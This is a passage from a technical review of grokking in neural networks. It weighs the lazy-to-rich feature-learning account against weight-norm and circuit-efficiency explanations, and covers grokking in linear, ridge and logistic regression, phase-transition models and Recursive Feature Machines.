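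The critical dimension fell gradually from the start. If the features had stayed fixed until grokking, it should have stayed flat and then dropped. In the fully connected network that learned permutation composition, it fell during all four stages that Chou and colleagues distinguished: before the network fitted the training data, during the plateau, during the rise in test accuracy, and afterward. Across the six combinations of task and architecture, between 20% and 80% of the total fall on training data came before test accuracy began to rise, compared with 5% to 50% on test data.

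The test figures matter more, because a network can separate its training examples by memorizing them. They also vary widely. Finding half of the improvement before test accuracy rises rules out a sudden switch from fixed features to useful ones, while finding only 5% of it there is close to what the lazy-to-rich account predicts.

These percentages also cover both the period before the network fits its training data and the plateau that follows. Only changes in the earlier period contradict the claim that the network memorizes with its initial features.

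The training settings made a long lazy phase unlikely. Most of the networks used AdamW with strong weight decay. For the fully connected network on modular addition, decay alone would shrink the weights by a factor of e in about 2,000 steps at the initial learning rate, or about 125 epochs of a 2,000-epoch run. The experiments are good evidence about grokking under common settings, but they don't test networks deliberately made lazy with a large α.

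### Gradual or sudden?

Zheng and colleagues found a sharp change in representations at the time of grokking, whereas Chou and colleagues found a gradual one. The tasks differ, but part of the disagreement could come from the choice of scale. For a pair of classes, manifold capacity is 2 divided by the critical dimension. Suppose that the critical dimension falls steadily from 20 to 2:

| Progress of the fall | Critical dimension | Capacity |
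|---|---|---|
| Start | 20 | 0.10 |
| 50% | 11 | 0.18 |
| 90% | 3.8 | 0.53 |
| End | 2 | 1.00 |

More than half of the total rise in capacity happens during the last tenth of the fall. The same training run would look gradual on one plot and sudden on the other, so neither the steady fall nor the sharp rise is strong evidence about whether learning changes abruptly.

*Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay* (2026) provides evidence of early improvement using a simpler measure. It compares the average similarity of held-out representations from the same class with that of representations from different classes. In networks trained with an added pressure toward the task's true structure, the gap between these two averages widened during the plateau, thousands of epochs before accuracy jumped. An equally strong pressure toward a shuffled structure produced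 almost no gap until late in training. The result shows that useful features can build up while test accuracy is flat, but it doesn't show whether this happens in ordinary networks, which are trained without the added pressure.

### Alignment on training and test data

Chou and colleagues also measured alignment, using only the readout's part of the kernel. For two inputs, this part is the inner product of their representations, φ(x) · φ(x′). The alignment is high when inputs with the same label have similar representations and inputs with different labels don't. Under some simplifying assumptions, higher alignment means a faster initial drop in squared error when training a new readout from zero on the frozen encoder.

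Before grokking, alignment was much higher on training data than on test data. In the fully connected network on permutation composition, the difference peaked around when the network finished fitting the training set, then shrank toward zero as the network grokked. In most of the other networks, the average difference was also largest after fitting ended and before test accuracy began to rise.

Chou and colleagues interpret this as a bias in the readout. Its updates favor the training examples, so the readout adapts to them before the encoder has representations that would work on new inputs. On this view, grokking happens when the slower encoder catches up.

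The alignment formula depends only on the encoder's representations and the labels, not on the readout weights W. Random initial features don't depend on which examples are in the training set, so with a random split they should give about the same alignment on the training and test sets, apart from effects of the sets' sizes. A large difference therefore suggests that the encoder has already adapted to the training labels. This is stronger evidence against memorization with fixed features than the gradual fall in critical dimension, because it shows that the encoder contributes to memorization.

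In comparison runs that didn't grok, the difference was much smaller. But most of those runs also used more data (75% of the permutation table instead of 42%, for example), and more data would narrow the difference in any network. The modular addition Transformer gives a fairer comparison, since both versions trained on 60% of the pairs. The run that grokked used an output scale of 2, while the one that didn't used an output scale of 0.3 and a learning rate nearly seven times higher.

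Alignment differed in level between the training and test sets but tended to rise and fall on both together. When Chou and colleagues varied the output scale of the modular addition Transformer, the step-by-step changes in training and test alignment had a correlation close to 1 at every setting. For loss and accuracy, the correlation between training and test changes became negative at output scales above 1, where the network grokked. Test alignment could therefore show progress earlier than accuracy does. Kumar and colleagues saw alignment rise steadily in polynomial regression, but it rose and fell in some of Chou and colleagues' newer runs, so its level isn't always a direct measure of progress.

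### Is grokking on MNIST an artefact?

Chou and colleagues repeated the MNIST experiment of Ziming Liu and colleagues, using 1,000 images and initial weights six times the usual size. They argue that the delay in generalisation is an artefact of this setup.

A linear probe, which is a separate, strongly regularized linear classifier, was trained on the encoder's representations at each stage. Its accuracy shows how well a good readout could do with the current features. Before the network's test accuracy rose, the probe's accuracy fell and the critical dimension increased, so the representations were getting worse. The gap between training and test accuracy was also much larger for the network than for the probe, which indicates that the network's readout had overfitted. Neither the delay nor these warning signs appeared with ordinary initial weights and 10,000 images.

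This is a good reason not to treat MNIST as a clean example of slow, steady feature learning, but it is weaker evidence that features play no part in the delay. Chou and colleagues emphasize measurements from before test accuracy rises, and representations that deteriorate at first could still improve later and cause the rise. The comparison run also changed both the weight scale and the amount of data, so we can't tell from it which mattered.

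Nor is an unusual setup an objection in itself, because the lazy-to-rich account predicts a delay when large initial weights make a network lazy.

The low final accuracy of about 80% is harder to explain. Chou and colleagues contrast it with the 98% or so that a support vector machine, a standard type of classifier, can reach on MNIST. Scores that high normally take far more than 1,000 training images, so the comparison probably exaggerates the network's failure. But support vector machines with an ordinary fixed kernel do well on MNIST even with limited data. This is a problem for the lazy-to-rich account, which requires the initial kernel to suit the task poorly.

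Large random outputs at initialization could also explain the poor early test accuracy. Multiplying the weights of three layers by six multiplies the initial output by 6³, or 216, if the network has no bias terms. Training cancels this random output on the training images but only partly on others, and the remainder would spoil test predictions even if the features were good. Subtracting the initial output, as Kumar and colleagues do, removes this source of error, so repeating the probe measurements with that correction would help to show whether the random output is responsible.

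### What the kernel learns

Several studies have examined which functions the kernel favors as it changes. Sparse parity is a good test because the relevant features are easy to identify. With 40 inputs, there are 9,880 sets of three inputs, and the kernel of a very wide network at random initialization gives them all equal weight. By the 1/Λ rule, a fixed kernel would need on the order of 10,000 examples, so a network that generalizes from 1,200 must have learned features.

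In *Feature Learning Dynamics under Grokking in a Sparse Parity Task*, Sanguino Baustiste, Bachmann and colleagues (2024) tracked the kernel's eigenfunctions during training. While the network was overfitting, the eigenfunctions gave spurious features that didn't generalize. Later, the top eigenfunctions aligned well with the inputs that determine the label, and the network generalized.

In modular addition, the useful features are waves. Jennifer Lin's *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK* (2025), as summarized in *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, found that the leading directions of the kernel in trained Transformers and fully connected networks lined up with families of waves, and that this alignment changed as the networks grokked. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* reports a similar pattern in its own networks, where waves in the kernel sharpened after training accuracy was already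 high.

These results support the second half of the lazy-to-rich account, in which the kernel acquires the features that the task needs. They are weaker evidence for the first half, in which the kernel stays nearly fixed while the network overfits. If the kernel's top eigenfunctions are useless during overfitting, the kernel may still have its initial form, or it may have moved in directions that only help with memorization. The two-example kernel with labels (1, −1) shows how a kernel can move and become less suitable for the task.

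### Is slow feature learning enough?

A defender of the account could drop the strictly lazy phase and claim only that features change more slowly than the network fits its training data. This is enough to produce grokking in a toy model. Suppose that training error shrinks as e^(−t/10), that the features have covered a share 1 − e^(−t/1000) of the distance to their final form by time t, and that test accuracy jumps when this share reaches 60%. Training error then falls to 1% of its initial value by t ≈ 46, but test accuracy doesn't jump until t ≈ 916.

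| Time | Training error remaining | Feature progress |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.7% | 5% |
| 200 | Practically zero | 18% |
| 916 | Practically zero | 60%, and test accuracy jumps |

The features change fastest at the very beginning, so there is no lazy phase and no transition in how the network learns. The network still groks, and more than half of its feature learning happens before it is visible in the test accuracy. This version predicts the gradual improvement that Chou and colleagues measured, and it is close to their own conclusion that the encoder learns more slowly than the readout fits.

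Much of the original theory still holds even if the features are never exactly fixed before grokking. In the polynomial model, increasing the output scale α slows feature learning relative to fitting, so α can still control the delay. Similarly, in the lazy stage of Tian's three-stage theory, the output layer does most of the fitting while a signal to the hidden layer is already building up.

The weaker version is less precise. Mohamadi and colleagues' bound on kernel methods applies only to features that don't depend on the labels, and the early part of Lyu and colleagues' theorem describes a network that reaches a kernel solution. If the encoder has already adapted to the training labels, neither result explains exactly why the network fails on new inputs at that stage. The failure could come from features that are still mostly random, or from features the network has learned for memorizing.

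The claim that grokking results from slow feature learning could also be too easy to satisfy, because in almost any case of grokking, something useful must develop more slowly than the training error falls. The claim is informative only if researchers measure the speed of feature learning separately from test accuracy and show that changing this speed changes the delay before the network generalizes.

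One such experiment would save the network's kernel at initialization, when the network has just fitted its training data, and after grokking. Each saved kernel could then be used, without further changes, to learn the same task from the same examples. If the first two kernels generalize about equally badly and only the last does well, the early movement contributed little, and the account holds in its weaker form even if kernel distance rose from the start. If the kernel saved at fitting already generalizes well, the network had useful features when it finished memorizing, and the delay must have another cause, most likely in the readout. Freezing the encoder at that point and continuing to train the readout would test this directly. If the network still groks, it didn't need further feature learning.

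## Are the lazy-to-rich and weight-norm explanations the same?

The main alternative to the lazy-to-rich explanation is that grokking is delayed because the weight norm changes slowly, rather than because features are learned slowly. The two explanations are different, but they make the same predictions in the most common experiment, where large initial weights shrink under weight decay. Experiments can distinguish them by letting the norm rise, holding it fixed, or penalizing something other than the norm.

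### A band of weight norms

*Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) explained the delay by how training and test loss depend on the weight norm. Liu et al. trained networks at many fixed norms, rescaling the weights after every step to hold the norm constant, and recorded both losses. Plotted against the norm, the training loss was L-shaped, high at small norms and close to zero at larger ones. The test loss was U-shaped and lowest in a band around some norm w_c.

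On this account, a network that starts above the band can fit its training data without entering it. Weight decay then shrinks the weights as e^(−λt), so they reach the band after about

(1/λ) log(w₀/w_c),

where w₀ is the initial norm. Without any regularization, a network that starts above the band should never generalize. One that starts below it should generalize quickly at any weight decay.

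Both predictions held for a student network trained to copy a teacher. With doubled initial weights, the student failed to generalize at λ = 0, generalized late at λ = 0.03 and generalized sooner at λ = 1. With halved weights, it generalized quickly at all three values of λ. In a one-layer Transformer learning modular addition, the time to generalize was inversely proportional to weight decay over about two orders of magnitude.

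Other results fit less well. Networks trained on MNIST with very weak weight decay generalized sooner than the formula predicts, and a network trained to predict a property of molecules grokked with no weight decay. Liu and colleagues suggested that training implicitly regularized these networks somewhat.

*Omnigrok* also includes representations in its explanation. A network that starts from random codes for the numbers has to learn on the order of p² sums, while one with well-ordered codes has to learn only on the order of p answers. The network therefore needs a smaller weight norm once its codes are ordered, and an initial norm that suits the random codes is then too large. Liu and colleagues use this to explain why addition groks at ordinary initial weights and MNIST doesn't. On this account, the network has to shrink its weights and also improve its representation, which is already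 close to feature learning.

### Circuits that need less norm

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah et al., 2023) compares solutions instead of norms. In the paper, a circuit is any internal mechanism that turns inputs into scores, and it is efficient if it produces large scores from small weights. Larger scores for correct answers reduce the cross-entropy loss, but weight decay penalizes the weights that produce them. Training therefore shifts weight norm from less efficient circuits to more efficient ones. A network groks if its generalizing circuit is more efficient than its memorizing circuit but is learned more slowly.

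Varma and colleagues illustrated this with a simulation in which the two circuits were fixed lookup tables and training changed only their strengths. The simulation grokked when the generalizing table was more efficient than the memorizing table and learned more slowly. When they made the generalizing table less efficient, test loss stayed high. When both tables learned at the same speed, test loss fell along with training loss. These runs show that the differences in efficiency and speed are enough to produce grokking. But the learning speeds were set by hand, so the simulation doesn't explain why a real generalizing circuit would learn slowly, for which late feature learning is one possible reason.

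Efficiency also explains why the size of the training set matters. A memorizing circuit has to store each new example, so it needs more norm as the dataset grows, while a circuit that computes the rule doesn't. Suppose memorizing takes 1 unit of squared norm per example and computing the rule takes 1,000 units in total. The rule then needs less norm than memorizing once the dataset exceeds 1,000 examples. Stronger weight decay multiplies the penalty on both circuits by the same factor, so it should leave this critical size unchanged.

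Varma and colleagues used this reasoning to predict two new effects, then found both. In ungrokking, a network that has already generalized returns to poor test accuracy when training continues on a dataset well below the critical size. In semi-grokking, a network trains on a dataset near the critical size, and its test accuracy rises late and only partway, reaching 83% in one run.

Ungrokking is good evidence for the efficiency explanation because the lazy-to-rich explanation gives no reason to expect it. Removing training examples is enough to make a network lose useful features it has already learned.

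Later theory has kept this idea and made it more exact. In a homogeneous network of degree L, a natural measure of efficiency is the margin divided by ‖w‖ to the power L, which is the margin at fixed norm. In the theorem by Lyu and colleagues, training starts in the lazy regime, and its late phase favors solutions that are efficient by this measure.

Kumar and colleagues also accept most of the circuit account. They equate its memorizing circuit with the lazy regime, its generalizing circuit with the rich regime, and the slow learning of the generalizing circuit with late feature learning. They reject only the claim that the generalizing solution necessarily needs less weight norm.

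### Grokking while the norm rises

Their counterexample is a two-layer network whose weight norm rose as it grokked addition modulo 23 without weight decay. They saw similar learning curves for several other moduli between 13 and 31.

The norm also rose in their polynomial regression model, because the useful feature there is extra weight along β, which the network has to add to learn the target. The squared weight norm is the number of hidden units times the trace of M. With d = 100, ε = 0.1, α = 1 and |β|² = 100, the trace starts at 100, and learning the target adds |β|²/(αε) = 1,000. If the other directions keep their weight, the norm grows by a factor of √11, or about 3.3.

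More recent experiments support this. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports that the weight norm rose throughout training in networks that grokked addition and subtraction using Adam without weight decay. It therefore concludes that grokking does not require a falling norm. Chou and colleagues cite Satvik Golechha's 2024 report of similar behavior on MNIST under a modified loss.

These runs refute the claim that the norm must fall, but they are weaker evidence against the efficiency explanation. That explanation concerns the norms that two solutions need to produce the same outputs, whereas the experiments compare one network's norm at two times. In the modular addition run, training loss was still about 0.06 when training accuracy reached 100%, so part of the later rise in norm may come from fitting the labels more closely. If a network starts with small weights, its norm also has to grow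 even if it is converging to the solution with the smallest norm.

The efficiency account still does not fully explain these runs, because it relies on weight decay to favor the efficient circuit. Without weight decay, something else has to favor the generalizing solution. In the polynomial model, error patterns that the initial kernel corrects slowly can do this.

### Why test loss depends on the norm at all

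Lyu and colleagues point out that a homogeneous network can represent the same classifiers at every weight norm. So if networks generalize well only within a certain range of norms, it must be because the norm affects which classifier training finds.

In the lazy-to-rich account, the right-hand side of the U arises because networks held at larger norms are lazier and should find solutions closer to the kernel's, which generalize poorly on a task that needs learned features. This account would also predict the curve in *Omnigrok*, so the curve can't be used to distinguish it from the weight-norm account.

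The two accounts also give the same transition time if w_c is the norm of an ordinary initialization. In that case, w₀/w_c is the initialization scale κ, and the formula from *Omnigrok* becomes (1/λ) log κ, the time that Lyu and colleagues derived. The accounts differ on what happens before the transition. In Lyu and colleagues' theorem, the network still behaves like a kernel method while its norm falls, so shrinking the weights doesn't improve its predictions until the norm is small enough for the features to change.

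For homogeneous networks, the two accounts are hard to distinguish if w_c can depend on the output scale α. Changing α seems to separate them because it doesn't change the initial norm, and on MNIST, lowering α to 0.0001 removed the delay that large initial weights had caused. But a defender of the norm account could reply that lowering α raises w_c. In a three-layer homogeneous network, dividing α by 10,000 multiplies the norm needed for a given output by 10,000^(1/3), or about 22, so the enlarged weights may no longer lie above the band. The norm account would then depend on the size of the weights relative to what the labels require, which is a measure of laziness.

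### Trading weight decay against output scale

Kumar and colleagues proposed that weight decay helps by forcing a network out of the lazy regime. Weight decay pulls on every weight, whether or not that preserves the kernel, so a lazy network under strong weight decay can't stay lazy for long. They reasoned that making the network lazier should cancel the effect of stronger weight decay, and tested this on a one-layer Transformer that learned modular addition:

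| Output scale α | Weight decay | Result | Weight decay per step if the learning rate is η₀/α² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | Long delay | 1 (reference) |
| 0.5 | 5 | No delay | 5 |
| 1.4 | 5 | Delay returns | 0.64 |

The first three columns support their account. Weight decay is the same in the last two runs, but the lazier network groks late.

The last column gives another explanation. If this experiment followed the η₀/α² rule for the learning rate, AdamW shrank the weights more slowly per step in the final run than in the first. In that case, the norm account would also predict that the delay returns.

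### Other penalties can cause grokking

If grokking depended on shrinking the weight norm, penalizing a different quantity shouldn't work as well. *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau, 2025) tested two replacements for weight decay in a network that learned addition modulo 97 from 40% of the table. One penalized the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of the weights, and the other penalized the nuclear norm, the sum of a weight matrix's singular values. The network grokked with either penalty, and weaker penalties lengthened the delay.

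Under the L1 penalty, the L2 weight norm rose even though the network generalized. The two norms can move in opposite directions when a network shifts from many small weights to a few large ones. For example, a hundred weights of 0.1 have an L1 norm of 10 and an L2 norm of 1, while four weights of 2 have an L1 norm of 8 and an L2 norm of 4.

Notsawo and colleagues also proved a general version of the two-phase picture. If the loss is steep enough around the initial weights, a weakly penalized model first fits its training data while staying within a fixed distance of them. It then takes on the order of 1/(ηλ) further steps to bring the penalized quantity close to its minimum, where λ is the strength of the chosen penalty. The scaling that earlier experiments found for weight decay is therefore not specific to the L2 norm. They did not prove that the late solution generalizes, which depends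 on whether the penalty suits the task.

Their sparse recovery experiments cover a case where it doesn't. The task was to find 100 unknown coefficients, only five of them nonzero, from 30 measurements. With a small L1 penalty, the model fitted the measurements early and found the right coefficients much later.

With large initial weights and weight decay alone, the norm fell and the test error dropped abruptly, but the model never found the right coefficients. The test error dropped because reducing the norm removed the error left over from initialization. But weight decay leads to the solution with the smallest sum of squares, which contains only the part of the true coefficients that lies along the measured directions. For 30 random measurements of 100 unknowns, that part makes up on average 30% of the true coefficients' squared length.

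Weight decay can work in a deeper model, where each coefficient is a product of several weights. Notsawo and colleagues found that with more than two factors, large initial weights and small weight decay produced grokking again. If a coefficient a is a product of L weights, the smallest possible sum of their squares is L|a|^(2/L). For L = 2 this is proportional to |a|, as in the L1 penalty, and for larger L it favors sparse solutions even more strongly. The effect of weight decay therefore depends on how the network uses its weights, so we can't tell from the norm alone whether a solution will generalize.

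### Holding the norm fixed

In ordinary runs with weight decay, networks grok at fairly similar weight norms. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) found that five networks of width 512 had an average root-mean-square weight of 0.0219 when they grokked, with a spread of 0.0032. In *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, the norm was lower at generalization than at memorization in all 14 runs with a clear delay between the two. But weight decay lowers the norm whether or not this helps the network generalize, so these results don't establish that a lower norm causes grokking.

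Fixing the weight norm during training is a stronger test. Liu and colleagues trained a Transformer on modular addition with the norm held at 0.8 times its usual initial value, and the grokking delay nearly disappeared. Both explanations predict this result, the lazy-to-rich one because smaller weights make the network less lazy.

*The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* reports a more detailed experiment on addition modulo 59. Once each network had memorized its training data, the experimenters rescaled its weights after every step to hold the norm at a chosen multiple of the value at which unconstrained networks grokked. Each entry is the median number of steps to grok:

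| Held norm, relative to the usual value | Learning rate 0.001 | Learning rate 0.008 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 1,492 | 587 |
| 1.00 | 4,077 | 1,256 |
| 1.15 | 13,426 | 8,007 |
| 1.30 | 27,925 | 16,893 |

The networks grokked at every norm in the table, so grokking didn't require a particular norm or a falling one. But the norm strongly affected the delay, which roughly tripled with each increase of 0.15, though it grew more slowly at the largest norms. Rescaling the weights once and then letting the norm change shifted the grokking time by at most about 15%.

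*What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (Lyle, Sokar and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the weight norm matters because it changes the effective learning rate, which is the size of an update relative to the size of the weights. With an optimizer such as Adam, whose steps don't shrink with the gradient, this rate is roughly η/‖w‖. Larger weights therefore change direction more slowly, so the features that depend on them also change more slowly.

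In one experiment, a one-block Transformer without layer normalization, trained on 20% of the addition table modulo 117, generalized quickly and consistently when its weights were periodically rescaled to keep their norm roughly constant. When the norm was free to change, the network needed strong weight decay to do the same. In a version with layer normalization, raising the learning rate to 0.01 could start grokking on demand, even after several hundred thousand steps. Raising it to 0.001 changed the activation patterns too little and didn't work.

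These results support late feature learning, but features that change are not always useful. When Lyle and colleagues added layer normalization, their fixed-norm networks no longer generalized unless weight decay was also applied to the normalization layers' scale parameters. They attribute the failure to overly large inputs to attention, which made attention hard to train.

The effective learning rate doesn't explain the results in the table above. Raising the held norm from 0.85 to 1.30 reduces η/‖w‖ by a factor of about 1.5 but lengthens the delay about 19-fold. An eightfold change in the learning rate itself changes the delay by a factor of only about 1.7 to 3.2. Something else about the larger norm must lengthen the delay in these networks.

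One possible reason a larger weight norm delays generalization is that it increases the output scale. The networks have three weight matrices, so a norm 1.5 times as large multiplies their outputs by roughly 3.6. An experiment could test this explanation by keeping the norm high and dividing the outputs by the same factor, which would return the delay to normal if the norm acts through the output scale. The fixed-learning-rate runs by Singh and colleagues make this explanation less likely, because a larger output scale made their Transformer generalize sooner under AdamW and cross-entropy. But they used a different architecture, and neither study tracked the kernel while varying the norm.

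A change in the representation may be closer to the immediate cause of grokking than the norm is. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) tracks the entropy of the representation's spectrum, which falls as the representation concentrates in fewer directions. A comparison of networks with matched norms indicated that this fall, not a growing norm, immediately precedes generalization.

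### Four combinations

A network can start lazy or non-lazy, and its norm can fall or rise. Networks have grokked in all four combinations. In the matrix completion example of Lyu and colleagues, the network starts lazy and its norm falls. Its squared norm begins at 19,400, while the best late solution needs a squared norm of only about 33.

Kumar and colleagues found that the one-layer Transformer on addition modulo 113 leaves its linearization early. In the same setup, Liu and colleagues found that the weight norm rose during overfitting, then fell below its initial value as the network generalized. In the XOR theorem of Xu and colleagues, features change substantially at the first step, and without weight decay, the weights along the cluster directions keep growing.

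The predictions below are based on the strict form of each account. In the lazy-to-rich account, features stay nearly fixed until the network has fitted its training data. In the weight-norm account, a falling norm causes generalization. Linear models such as Musat's two-weight example are a separate case because they grok as their norm falls but never leave the lazy regime.

| Start | Norm after the early fit | Example that groks | Lazy-to-rich prediction | Weight-norm prediction |
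|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lazy | Falls | Matrix completion, Lyu and colleagues | Delay | Delay |
| Lazy | Rises | Polynomial regression, Kumar and colleagues | Delay, if the features can still change | No late generalization |
| Not lazy for long | Falls | One-layer Transformer with weight decay, Liu and colleagues | No delay, unless useful features still form slowly | Delay |
| Not lazy | Rises | Noisy XOR clusters, Xu and colleagues | No delay | No delay |

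## Which cases of grokking does the account not explain?

Researchers have found grokking in linear, ridge and logistic regression. The output of these models is linear in their weights, so their kernels never change and they stay lazy however long they train. Under the lazy-to-rich account, such models should never grok.

### Linear regression with an error threshold

Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai (2023), in *Grokking in Linear Estimators*, trained a linear student to copy a linear teacher, using Gaussian inputs and squared error. Let D be the difference between their weight vectors. The student's error on a new input x is D · x, a Gaussian variable with variance |D|², so the test loss is |D|². A prediction counts as correct if its squared error is below a threshold ε. When the loss is L, the share of correct predictions is therefore

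accuracy = erf(√(ε/(2L))),

where erf is the error function, which rises from 0 to 1. The experiments used ε = 0.001, and the test loss started at about 1:

| Test loss | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% |
| 0.1 | 8% |
| 0.01 | 25% |
| 0.001 | 68% |
| 0.0001 | 99.8% |

If the loss falls exponentially, each tenfold reduction takes the same time. The first two reductions raise accuracy by about 23 percentage points and the next two by about 75. Accuracy looks nearly flat and then jumps, although the student learns in the same way throughout.

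Training accuracy jumps first because the two losses weight the same errors differently. For each eigenvalue Λ of the kernel, the part of D in the corresponding direction shrinks as e^(−2ηΛt/n). Directions with small Λ shrink slowly, but they contribute little to the training loss, which multiplies each squared error by Λ/n. The test loss weights all directions equally. Late in training, it is 1/(1 − √(d/n))² times the training loss, or about 380 times when there are 0.9 input dimensions per example.

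For a very strict threshold, the delay between 95% training accuracy and 95% test accuracy is approximately

log(1/(1 − √(d/n))) / (2η(1 − √(d/n))²)

steps. At a learning rate of 0.01, this is about 41 steps for d/n = 0.1 and 56,000 for d/n = 0.9. The delay grows without limit as d/n approaches 1. Above 1, the training data leave part of D undetermined, and the student never fully generalizes.

Large initial weights can also lengthen the delay in this model. Multiplying the student's initial weights by κ multiplies both losses by about (1 + κ²)/2, which has the same effect as making the threshold stricter by that factor, or about 50 times stricter for κ = 10. So a delay that grows with the initialization scale does not by itself show that a network started lazy.

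The features do not change in Levi and colleagues' model. They conclude that the jump in accuracy is an artefact of how they define accuracy and doesn't mark a move from memorization to understanding. A defender of the lazy-to-rich account could accept this and count only a delayed fall in test loss as grokking. That would exclude this model, whose test loss falls from the first step, but not ridge regression.

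### Ridge regression

The proof in *To Grok Grokking* covers a model with m fixed features, trained on n examples with weight decay λ, where m is larger than n. The initial weights are random, each with variance κ².

As in Musat's two-weight model, one part of the weight vector changes only through weight decay. Here, it is the part perpendicular to all the training examples' features. Until this part has shrunk, it adds random errors to predictions on new inputs.

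For Gaussian features with variance 1/m, the paper derives a bound on each of the two times. The training loss falls below ε after at most

n log(14mκ²/ε) / (2ηΛ)

steps, where Λ is the smallest kernel eigenvalue. The test loss stays above ε for at least

log((m − n)κ²/(8mε)) / (2.02ηλ)

steps. The default experiment had 100 examples, 1,000 features, κ = 1, η = 1, λ = 0.0001 and ε = 0.01. Random matrix theory puts Λ at about 0.47, so the bounds are roughly 1,500 steps for training and 12,000 for testing. At step 1,500, the test loss should still be about 0.67. Using a tenth of the weight decay would raise the second bound to 120,000 and leave the first unchanged.

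The second bound grows with the initialization scale as (1/(ηλ)) log κ. Lyu and colleagues derived the same expression for the time at which a homogeneous network leaves the kernel regime, but the model here never leaves that regime.

In this experiment, a model that always outputs zero would count as having generalized. The teacher's weight vector has length 1, so its outputs have an average square of 1/m, or 0.001, which is a tenth of the threshold. The late improvement comes almost entirely from the random initial function disappearing. The theorem also allows harder targets, because with enough examples ε can be much smaller than the target's typical size.

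Ridge regression therefore fits the training data early and generalizes only after a long delay in test loss, even though its features never change. If the weights started at zero, they would have no component perpendicular to the training inputs for weight decay to remove, and this source of delay would vanish.

### The same time scale with and without feature learning

Kim separates the weight directions that matter for generalization from those that don't. In a synthetic linear model with 60 weights and 8 training examples, 8 directions affect the training predictions. Another 12 affect only predictions on new inputs, and the remaining 40 affect neither. Weight decay shrinks the last two groups at the same rate, but only the group of 12 delays the fall in test loss.

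Kim confirmed this by multiplying the weights' component along the 12 directions by a factor c after the model had fitted its data. The change left every training prediction the same and shifted the relaxation time by 480 log c steps, as the theory predicts. A tenfold increase in the component adds about 1,100 steps.

Kim also trained a two-layer network on addition modulo 17, using 158 of the 289 pairs and initial weights five times the usual size. The network fitted the training pairs after about 400 steps and reached 90% test accuracy after about 10,500. Late in training, the test loss approached its final level at a rate of 0.00045 per step, compared with 0.0006 in the linear theory.

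However, this network's features were changing. At step 2,000, Kim recorded which weight directions affected only predictions on new inputs, then followed the weights along those directions. The weights' component along them shrank several times more slowly than the test loss, which Kim attributes to rotation of the network's gradients. The fixed-feature formula therefore gives roughly the right timing for a network whose features aren't fixed, though this is only one network with one random start. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* also accepts that 1/(ηλ) timing can't identify feature learning, although it derives that scaling from a lazy-to-rich transition.

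### Logistic regression near the edge of separability

Linear models can also grok without weight decay. In *Grokking at the Edge of Linear Separability*, Beck, Levi and Bar Sinai (2024) studied a classifier with one informative input, which is 1 for one class and −1 for the other, and d inputs that contain only noise with standard deviation σ. They trained it by gradient descent on the logistic loss.

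Let b be the weight on the informative input and S the vector of weights on the noise. The classifier's test accuracy is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below b/(σ|S|). In the main experiment σ was 5, so 90% accuracy required b to be about 6.4 times |S|. Perfect accuracy requires the ratio b/|S| to grow without limit.

Whether this happens depends on whether the noise inputs alone can separate the two classes in the training set:

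- If they can, b and |S| keep growing together. The classifier goes on using the noise, and its test accuracy levels off below 100%.
- If they can't, S converges to a finite vector while b grows roughly as log t. Test accuracy then approaches 100%.

For large random datasets, the boundary lies at d/n = 1/2. Just below it, the noise almost separates the classes, and the final value of |S| is finite but very large. The loss is nearly flat in this direction, so training follows the overfitted solution for a long time before S levels off and b becomes dominant. Test loss rises and then falls. With 40,000 examples, Beck and colleagues saw substantial grokking only near the boundary, where the delay can become arbitrarily long.

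As in ridge regression, the features never change, but here the delay comes from a nearly flat direction in the training loss. Beck and colleagues conjecture that grokking generally occurs near critical points of this kind. Montanari and Wang's feature-learning network also had its longest delays when the dataset was just above the smallest sufficient size, so a critical dataset size is compatible with either mechanism.

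*Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (2023) reports grokking in linear models and in Gaussian processes, which are kernel methods. It attributes the delay to a search guided by both error and model complexity, and finds that adding irrelevant input dimensions can lengthen the delay. The Gaussian process is a less clear exception than the linear models, because the delay appeared while the researchers were tuning its hyperparameters, which can include settings that change the kernel. No neural network leaves a lazy regime in this case, but the kernel may still change.

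### Feature learning as a phase transition

In other exceptions, the network learns features but does not start in the lazy regime. The XOR theorem of Xu and colleagues describes one such case, and the early kernel movement in ordinary networks suggests there are more.

*Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks* (Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel, 2023) studies networks trained with weight decay and random noise until the statistics of their weights stop changing. Its theory describes this final state and how it depends on the number of examples, the noise and the width. In one model, the target has a linear part and a cubic part, both of which depend on the same hidden direction.

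The network learns the linear part easily, and as it does, its hidden weights spread out along the hidden direction but remain centered on zero. The kernel therefore adapts to the task before the network learns the cubic part. When the noise falls below a critical level, some hidden units jump to weights near the teacher's, while the others stay near zero. Physicists call such a jump between two separate stable states a first-order transition. Rubin and colleagues compare the units that have jumped to droplets forming in vapor.

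In experiments with 150 input dimensions and 3,000 training examples, the cubic part began to appear at a noise variance of about 0.18. A fixed infinite-width kernel would need about half a million examples, because it treats all cubic functions alike. The early adaptation thus seems to let the network learn the harder feature from far less data.

This model doesn't have a fixed kernel before the transition. The second model, a network that learns modular addition, fits the lazy-to-rich account better. In the limit the theory describes, its kernel before the transition is still the infinite-width kernel, which doesn't distinguish addition from the many other functions with the same eigenvalue.

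Neither calculation explains a delay during training. The transition occurs as noise, width or dataset size changes, and the theory averages over all possible inputs, which removes the gap between training and test error. Rubin and colleagues showed the delay only numerically, using the cubic model with 600 examples and three widths. Networks with 700 hidden units had a sharp drop in test loss late in a run of 7 million epochs. This makes a phase transition a plausible cause of grokking, but the theory doesn't predict when grokking would happen.

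### Kernel machines that learn features

Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in non-neural models*, found grokking without a neural network or gradient descent. Their algorithm, the Recursive Feature Machine, repeats three steps:

1. Fit the training data exactly with a kernel method. One version uses the kernel (xᵀMx′)², where the matrix M starts as the identity.
2. Measure how strongly the fitted function responds to each direction in the input. To do this, multiply its gradient with respect to the input by its own transpose and average over the training examples.
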